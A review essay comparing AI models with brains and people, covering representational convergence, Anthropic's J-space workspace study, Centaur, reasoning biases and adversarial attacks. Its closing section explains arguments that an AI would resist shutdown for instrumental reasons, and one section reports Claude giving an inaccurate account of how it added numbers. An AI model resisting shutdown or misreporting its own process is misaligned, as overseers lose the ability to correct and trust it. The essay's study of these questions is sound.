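Other evidence suggests that similarity levels off early. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did clearly worse. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on a child-sized 100 million words was already close to the highest similarity they could get. More training helped it predict words but not brain activity. Some of the gain from size is probably real, but it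 seems to stop long before models reach the size of today's best systems.

### Emotion and animacy

A single score can also hide differences between kinds of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 Mandarin speakers and five language models to rate 766 words on ten dimensions, including movement, time, emotion and animacy (roughly, how closely a word relates to living things). They ranked the models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Higher-ranked models agreed more with people on eight dimensions, but there was no significant trend for emotion or animacy.

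Ratings alone reveal little about a model's representations, because they are its answers and not its internal activity. Hong and colleagues therefore also recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. They tested whether the ratings helped to explain how the listeners' activity followed the speaker's. Human and model ratings both helped, but they differed most for animacy, emotion and socialness. Without this result, a flat trend could also have meant that even GPT-3.5 agreed well with people about emotion.

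One explanation is that models lack the bodily and social experience behind these concepts. But lacking a body doesn't seem to explain the problem alone, because it should also affect perception and movement, and agreement on both improved. The evidence for any trend is also weaker than 100 data points per test would suggest, because they came from comparing only five models with the same 20 people. Developers haven't published the sizes of most of these models, so Hong and colleagues treat the models' ranking as a rough guide to capability.

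### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argued that images and text are both partial records of the same world, and that a model that has to do more tasks has fewer suitable ways to represent it. More capable models should therefore end up with similar representations.

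Researchers can test whether two models represent the world similarly by giving photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph and its caption, they list the closest other photographs in the vision model and the closest other captions in the language model, then count how many photographs on the first list have their captions on the second. If three of the ten nearest neighbours of a beach photograph match those of its caption, that item scores 0.3. With 1,000 items, the expected score for unrelated models is 10/999, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that this kind of agreement rose as models became more capable.

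*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when there is no real relationship. Wide layers can produce high scores by chance. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models is likely to score higher.

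Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, then repeating the whole analysis many times. This gives a threshold *c* that chance rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *s* is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. If *s* is 0.40 and *c* is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, but more capable models still increasingly shared nearest neighbours.

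*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The overall measures are global and depend on numerical distances, whereas counting neighbours is local and depends only on which items are close. The researchers therefore linked all the items in each model into a single network, starting with the closest pairs and skipping any link between items that were already connected. More capable models shared more links, but the trend weakened as the researchers required the lengths of those links to agree more exactly. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those things are.

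Their network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the total. Some of the global agreement they report is therefore local agreement measured in another way.

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (October 2026) reported what looks like the opposite of Gröger and colleagues' result. They applied RSA to 16 language models and found that the correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 across pairs of close neighbours, within the nearest 0.5 per cent of sentences. For example, two models might agree that recipes are far from football reports but disagree about which two recipes are most alike.

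These results are compatible because Wu and Khosla measured how strongly models agree at each scale, while Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement between vision and language models grows with capability.

The low figure for neighbours also needs some care, because correlations tend to shrink when everything compared is nearly the same. Suppose each model's distances consist of a part that both models share and a separate random error. The expected correlation is

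shared variance / (shared variance + error variance)

If the shared variance is 9 and the error variance is 8, the correlation is 9/17, or 0.53. Close neighbours are all a similar distance apart, so their shared variance might be only 0.9. The correlation would then be 0.9/8.9, or 0.10, even though the errors are no larger. Wu and Khosla show that their measure can be higher for neighbours than for all pairs, so the definition doesn't guarantee the result. But the smaller variation in distance among neighbours could still explain it.

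It is also unclear what the models are converging on. Wu and Khosla found less agreement when they replaced normal sentences with lists of words or with nonsense, which suggests that the regularities of language produce much of the agreement. People wrote the text language models learn from and took most of the photographs vision models learn from. Models could therefore be converging on how people describe and photograph the world, which may differ from how the world is.

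López-Cardona and colleagues extend the hypothesis to brains, reasoning that if models are approaching an accurate picture of reality, and brains have one too, models should become more like brains. They think the language studies they reviewed generally support this, although the evidence on model size is mixed. But they left out studies that dealt only with vision, where Linsley and colleagues found the best models becoming less like the brain. Models can apparently become more like one another in some respects without becoming more like brains.

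### From similar activity to shared computation

A high brain similarity score may have a trivial cause. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found in 2024 that sentence length and position in the passage accounted for most of an untrained model's success on one popular fMRI dataset. Trained models seem to capture more. The same year, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva found that some similarity remained in the brain's language regions after they accounted for information about individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word.

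If a score holds up after such checks, it shows that the model's activity contains information also reflected in the brain's response. It doesn't show that the two systems got that information by the same procedure. Two people can likewise both get 85 for 47 + 38 when only one of them used an abacus.

Experiments that change a model's similarity to the brain provide better evidence than correlations. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to be worse at predicting brain activity. These models did worse on language tests than comparison models that kept their similarity, while models trained to be more brain-like did better. The information that models share with brains therefore seems useful for language. But the same result would be expected if models and brains both use information such as who did what to whom, even if they compute it differently. To find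 out how a model computes it, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see how its answers change.

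## Mechanisms found inside AI models

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that a pattern of activity inside a model might be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If the pattern is instead part of the model's mechanism, changing it should change the output in the way researchers predicted.

The prediction needs to be specific. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might first identify the animal as a spider. If so, replacing its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. If the model produced gibberish instead, that would show only that the change had damaged it.

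Anthropic's researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it answered 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment and argues that LLMs have developed something like a structure that many neuroscientists attribute to the human brain.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In his account, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work at the same time and mostly in isolation. They share a global workspace, a limited-capacity store whose contents are available to all of them at once. If the smell of smoke enters the workspace, a person can mention it, remember leaving the stove on and decide to go and look. Information outside the workspace can still guide behaviour, for example by keeping the person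 upright as they walk to the kitchen, but the person can't describe it.

The theory is about conscious access, meaning which information people can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same functions in Claude and took no position on whether it has experiences.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The Jacobian lens finds patterns in the list that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the list *h* at one token would affect the final layer's list at that token and later ones. They then averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

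*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, same or later token) / ∂*h*(this layer, this token)

Multiplying a layer's activity by *J* and converting the result into word scores with the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates the words a model is generally disposed to output from one-off effects. Suppose adding a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts. The average is 2, so the lens links the pattern to "spider". If another pattern changes the score by 6, −3 and −3, the average is 0, so the lens does not link it to the word, despite its large effect in one text.

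Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these patterns, usually 25 at most, can account for. It makes up less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

### Five properties of a workspace

They tested the J-space for five properties of the human workspace:

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People can report its contents | Tell the model to think of a sport and name it, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It says rugby |
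| People can partly control its contents | Tell the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appears in the J-space but not in the text |
| It holds the steps of reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Many processes can use the same item | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | Beijing, Chinese, Asia |
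| Routine processing bypasses it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model says the passage is in French, but continues it in Spanish |

The lens selects patterns for their effect on what the model says, so the link with reporting is unsurprising. Selecting patterns this way did not guarantee the other four properties.

The swap worked less reliably overall than these examples suggest. In Sonnet 4.5, it produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time on 50 questions that, like the one about legs, needed an unstated intermediate step. In the test of whether many processes use the same item, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space, and results were especially poor for number words.

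The "spider" pattern might also contain a little of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting any reasoning. To check this, the researchers made the swaps at different depths in the network. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

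The best evidence that the J-space is special comes from an experiment that split the model's representation of a concept into two parts. The part in the J-space held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. When the researchers swapped only this part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped only the rest, this happened in 5 per cent of trials.

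### What the model lost without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, the model's score on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. It could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive and find facts in a passage about as well as before. But it became worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results instead.

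The damage doesn't fully match the division between deliberate and automatic tasks. Removing the J-space made the model worse at trivia questions, although Gurnee and colleagues count simple factual recall as automatic. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever a model can do without the J-space, but then automatic tasks would bypass the J-space by definition, and their doing so could no longer count as a similarity to people. A better test would be to list in advance the tasks that people can do without attention, then check whether the model can do them without its J-space.

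### Dehaene and Naccache's comparison with the brain

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the theory, discussed the results with Anthropic before publication. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they find several features of the human workspace in Claude. The J-space has reportable contents and limited capacity, and it connects to much of the rest of the network. Many different computations can use the same item in it, and it supports deliberate reasoning while routine processing goes on elsewhere.

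For a machine to have a full workspace, they require global availability, which they think the J-space provides, and self-monitoring, for which they see preliminary signs. For example, when Claude was told not to think about something, "damn" and words related to failure often appeared in its J-space. This is weak evidence of self-monitoring because Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the words were a response to failing rather than just to the instruction.

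Dehaene and Naccache also list features that are missing, different or unproven:

| Feature | In people | In Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition, or sudden all-or-nothing entry | Activity jumps to a sustained, widespread state about a quarter of a second after a stimulus | Not fully demonstrated |
| Capacity | Three or four items, by most estimates of working memory | About 25 word patterns, but far fewer separate ideas |
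| Dedicated cells | The theory predicts special nerve cells with long fibres | The same units carry J-space patterns and everything else |
| Self-sustaining activity | Loops between brain regions keep a thought going | No loops while the model processes a token |
| Memory of events | Lasting | A conversation leaves the weights unchanged |
| Body | Has a location and sends signals of pleasure and pain | None |

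Anthropic ran further tests in response to an early draft. In one, researchers gave the model a blend of two country names in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. This looks like ignition, but the model's overall activity switched almost as quickly as the J-space, so the switch may be a general feature of the middle layers rather than a sign of something entering a workspace.

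In another test, the model read long lists of unrelated words. Only about six of those words were in the J-space at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. This is closer to a person's capacity than the figure of 25, which was probably too high because several word patterns can belong to one idea.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In a version of one, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex helps people suppress a habitual response.

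Dehaene and Naccache conclude that Claude approximates the functional architecture of the human workspace, but they urge caution because of the differences. They also suggest that a workspace may be "a universal computational solution" for flexible processing that brains and machines both arrive at. Two cases are weak support for a universal claim, especially since Claude learned from text written by people. Dehaene and Naccache also have a stake in the success of workspace theory.

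### Other commentaries and a replication

Anthropic published three commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some of Claude's representations are unusually available for reporting and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a unified system. The lens selects patterns that influence later words, and these may have little else in common. They also point out that the workspace in global workspace theory connects specialised modules, which nobody has shown Claude to have.

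The other commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights are public:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak effect in the predicted direction |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
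| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Questions with an unstated intermediate step | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda suspects that the questions with an unstated step were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He thinks the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may be due to experimental error or a weaker model. He is convinced that language models keep intermediate results in a shared internal space, but takes no firm position on whether this space resembles a global workspace.

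*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied the lens to Google's small Gemma 3 model. "Spiders" was the top word in three of the middle layers when the model read about an animal that spins webs. But the article didn't test swapping the concept for another, so the concept may reflect the model's reasoning without affecting it. The evidence that models reason through the J-space therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

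### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An earlier Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), found a mechanism that looks much less human. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found paths that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, while another uses a learned pattern for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5.

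If the rough path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the model can find the answer without carrying.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one they had traced. Claude probably learned the explanation from text in which people describe their working. Explaining a sum is a separate skill from doing it, and nothing in training guarantees that Claude's explanation will match the method it uses.

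Even a wrong answer might not reveal which method a system used. A child who forgets to carry gets 85. Claude's method would also give 85 if the rough path were ten too low, because 85 is the only number between 78 and 87 that ends in 5.

People don't always add in columns either. Many would add 60 to 36 and take away 1. They also seem to have partly separate systems for exact and approximate arithmetic. In 1999 Dehaene and colleagues taught bilingual people new sums in one of their languages. The participants were slower to give exact answers in the other language, but no slower to give approximate ones. This is a little like the split in Claude, but people typically use an estimate to check an exact answer or to avoid working one out. They don't usually add by combining a rough size with a last digit.

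People's reports of their own calculations can be wrong in a similar way. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave eight-year-olds problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, where the 24s cancel out. Most of the children began answering too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said they had worked the problem out in full. They reported using the shortcut only later. Dehaene and Naccache note that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, but say there isn't enough evidence yet.

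Claude's arithmetic can also look more human when a problem has several steps. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the J-space in that order, and most people would go through the same numbers. A model might therefore take human-like steps through a problem but carry out each step differently from a person. Nobody has shown this in a single model, since the two studies used different versions of Claude.

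### Grid cells in trained networks

A network can also resemble a brain because of choices its designers made. Grid cells are nerve cells that help animals keep track of where they are. Each one fires when the animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced points that form a triangular grid across the floor. May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues discovered grid cells in rats in 2005.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained a network to work out its position from its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like activity. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei independently reported similar patterns that year. It looked as though any system that learned to track its position might develop grid cells, which would explain why animals have them.

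Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this idea in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of the successful networks developed grid-like units. The result depended heavily on the output the designers chose. Networks trained to give their position as coordinates didn't develop grids. Grids appeared when the networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which the designers had set to fire at one location and to be inhibited in a particular pattern around it.

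Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had also built networks with grid cells, replied that their theory already predicted which outputs would produce grids. This is a fair objection, because the 10 per cent figure depends on which settings Schaeffer's team tried. If brains use the right kind of output, the theory might still explain their grid cells. But both sides' results show that learning to track position isn't enough to produce grids.

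A resemblance to the brain is more convincing as a discovery if it still appears after changes to the design that shouldn't matter. Claude's workspace meets this standard fairly well. Anthropic didn't train the model to have one, and Nanda found at least part of it in a model from another company. But both models are transformers, which are designed with a shared list of numbers that every layer can read and add to, so some of the broadcasting is built in. The design alone doesn't explain, though, why the network amplifies some patterns in that list more than others. In the middle layers, the next stage of processing amplified J-space patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones.

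The likeness could also come from the training text, which is full of people reporting their thoughts and explaining their reasoning. Researchers could test this by training many networks of different designs, some on text and others on data without language, and counting how many in each group develop a workspace. The Jacobian lens would need changes to work on networks that don't produce words. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace, so finding a workspace made only of words in such a model would count against their explanation.

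## How AI behaviour compares with human behaviour

Researchers can also compare the behaviour of models and people. Test scores are the obvious starting point, but two test-takers can get the same score while getting completely different questions wrong.

### Measuring whether errors overlap

Suppose a person and a model each get eight questions out of ten right, and the person gets questions 3 and 7 wrong. If the model also gets 3 and 7 wrong, the two agree on all ten questions, meaning that on each one both are right or both are wrong. If the model gets 5 and 9 wrong instead, they agree on only six.

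Some agreement happens by chance. If the errors fell independently, both would be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrected for this with a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

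| Questions the model gets wrong | Observed agreement | *κ* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 and 9 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 5 and 9 | 60% | −0.25 |

Ten questions are too few for a real comparison, because a model that made its two errors at random would still share at least one with the person 38 per cent of the time.

Kappa is also hard to interpret for very accurate models. A model that got all ten questions right would agree with the person on 80 per cent of them, which is also the expected agreement, so *κ* would be 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that *κ* necessarily approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. A low value may therefore mean only that the model made few errors to compare.

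People don't make identical errors either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, the average *κ* between two people was 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on deliberately unusual pictures, and concludes that the differences in behaviour are still quite large. The two studies used different pictures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model doesn't need a *κ* of 1 to agree with people as closely as they agree with each other.

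### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes Centaur, an attempt to make a machine behave like a person. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote them all out as text. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two slot machines by pressing a key. The researchers then trained the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict each choice. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

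They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives each model's average loss, which is lower when the model gave people's actual choices a higher probability:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
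| A game about spaceships retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. In a game where people had to predict another player's moves, Centaur was right about human players 64 per cent of the time but about an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time. The original participants had also struggled with the artificial player.

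### Whether Centaur predicts people without working like them

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave the AI model Centaur tests that people can't pass. It recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a report in Science. The article adds that Centaur would respond in one millisecond if told to. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work quite differently inside.

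In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory should rule out some patterns, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. They think Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the training data. This is a good reason not to treat Centaur as an explanation of the mind, however well it predicts behaviour.

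In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order always to choose "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four, so they concluded that it relies on superficial patterns and doesn't really understand the tasks. But it did better with the real instructions, so it must use them to some extent. The misleading order is also an odd test of prediction. The text after it recorded the choices of a real person who often didn't choose "J", so anyone trying to predict that person's next choice should have ignored the order.

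Centaur has a more serious problem when it must make a whole series of choices itself. Suppose a person plays one slot machine 55 times and then a different one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but if it plays by itself it will never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur in both ways in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. When the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In a second slot-machine task, people explored more when they had more goes left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in that task, so the result may depend on the measure of exploration used.

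Binz accepts part of the criticism. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. In one example from the Nature paper, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory didn't, and used them to improve the theory until it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

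His later work comes closer to an answer, though he doesn't present it as one. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from established psychological principles. It has layers of memory that fade, and it stores only what it failed to predict. In simplified form, each update is

new memory = *α* × old memory + *β* × (what happened − what memory predicted)

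where *α* controls forgetting and *β* is the learning rate. If memory predicts 3 points, the player gets 5 and *β* is 0.4, CORE adds 0.8 to what is left of the old memory.

CORE has only 452,608 weights, but it predicted people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. That comparison may favour CORE, because Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to data from these studies, and Centaur's original training set probably didn't include them all. But CORE also beat an ordinary transformer of similar design in all 62. When CORE made its own choices, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that psychologists had found in people. It did badly on tasks that need planning or general knowledge, and Binz and Schulz say its detailed computations are still hard to interpret.

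CORE's success weakens the argument that Centaur must work like a person because it predicts people's choices well. The two models can predict many of the same choices, but they are very different, so they can't both closely copy the mental process behind those choices.

### Reasoning biases that fade with training

Language models can also share human biases without any training on psychology experiments. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. An example is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models make the same kind of mistake.

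Newer models seem to be losing some of this likeness. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. They compared base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The base models nearly always predicted people's responses better. The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks, and it grew over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

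| Generation | Gap between the base and instruction-trained models (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Cohen's *d* is the average difference divided by the typical spread, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. So the trend is consistent, but the gaps are modest. A model can also improve by becoming less human-like, as when it stops accepting bad arguments about roses. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning may overwrite human biases that the base model picked up from text.

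### Three older examples of unlike behaviour

Three of the best-known differences between models and people date from before 2025, so it matters whether newer models still show them.

Adversarial images are pictures that somebody has altered slightly to fool a network. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. This works because many tiny changes can add up. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. If a unit in the network multiplies each number by a weight of about 0.01 in size and adds the results, an attacker who moves each number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total can raise it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the total by only about 0.03.

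Altered pictures can still fool recent models. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported that such pictures fooled GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 more than 90 per cent of the time, even though the attackers had no access to the models' weights. A follow-up in 2026 reported that an improved attack nearly always worked on GPT-5 but usually failed on Claude 4. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that such changes also slightly influenced people, for example when they judged which of two pictures was more like a cat, but the effect was far weaker than on models.

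The reversal failure occurs when a model learns a fact in one direction but can't recall it in the other. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a fair test has to use a reversed statement that follows logically from the original. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies that Bob's wife is Alice, but "every dog is an animal" doesn't imply that every animal is a dog.

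The failure makes sense given how developers train these models. Learning to predict "Bob" after "Alice's husband is" adjusts the weights for that order but doesn't train the model to produce "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". A model can usually reverse the fact if the sentence is in the prompt, so the problem is recalling it from the weights.

Researchers have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a billion weights still answered almost no reversed questions after ordinary training. Its success rate rose to 50 per cent when sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" were added to the training text. The model is small, so the result doesn't show how often the best models of 2026 fail. Those models' training text often states well-known facts in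 both directions, and they can search for other facts.

Language models are also sensitive to how probable a text is, even when probability has nothing to do with the task. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked models to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The answer's probability mattered more than the question's, because a model that is unsure of the answer relies on what people usually write. For example, if its decoding favours the correct but unusual word by 3 to 1, and ordinary text favours a wrong word by 10 to 1, a model that combined these odds would choose the wrong word with a probability of 10/13, or 77 per cent. People do something similar when they read past a typo.

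Training models to reason helped a great deal but didn't remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), OpenAI's o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures. They showed leading models familiar things with a detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models counted correctly only about 17 per cent of the time, and when they were wrong, they usually gave the number for the unaltered version.

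### The uneven ability profile

AI systems often do very well on tasks that people find hard but fail on others that people find no harder. The New York Times mentions chatbots that let pawns move sideways in chess, a mistake that a child who knows the rules would not make. The abilities of late-2026 models are still uneven. Fable 5.2 designed a clever study for Mollick but didn't recognise that 182 pages was too long for a paper, and OpenAI's agents are three times as successful at monitoring training runs as at writing some kinds of code.

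AI abilities are uneven partly because developers can train a model more easily on tasks with answers a computer can check. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, for example, but no automatic test can reliably decide whether a paper needs cutting. The unevenness also seems strange because we judge it by what humans find difficult. People recognise faces effortlessly but most can't multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, so human abilities would also look uneven if a calculator were the standard.

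Newer models are better, but it is less clear that their abilities are more even. Some weaknesses have disappeared quickly, as the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 8 points for GPT-4 to 10 for GPT-5, because mathematics and reading reached full marks while memory storage stayed at zero. Raising every ability by the same amount would leave a profile just as uneven. Still, a weakness matters less to a user once the weakest ability is good enough for the job.

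### Whether machines would have human motives

People want food, safety and status because ancestors who wanted them left more descendants. Machines have no such history, and in 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun used this to argue that an intelligent machine needn't want to survive or dominate, because intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, illustrates the idea, because its formula works the same way whether the reward comes from curing diseases or collecting stamps. The word "almost" is needed because, for example, a very simple system couldn't represent a complicated goal.

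Some philosophers object that a sufficiently rational being would recognise what is morally good and want to do it. If they are right, the thesis fails for the most intelligent machines. But understanding a moral argument doesn't seem to guarantee caring about it, even in people. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals developers will give their machines.

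A machine without human drives might behave as if it had some of them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation, acquiring resources and protecting one's goals are useful for nearly any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so it would have a reason to prevent this even if it had no fear of death.

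Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this argument a mathematical form in 2021. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, the best one requires staying on three times out of four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the best one requires it 99 per cent of the time. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they can try to train a machine to accept being switched off. The argument also applies much less to a program that answers one question and stops than to one that pursues a goal for months.

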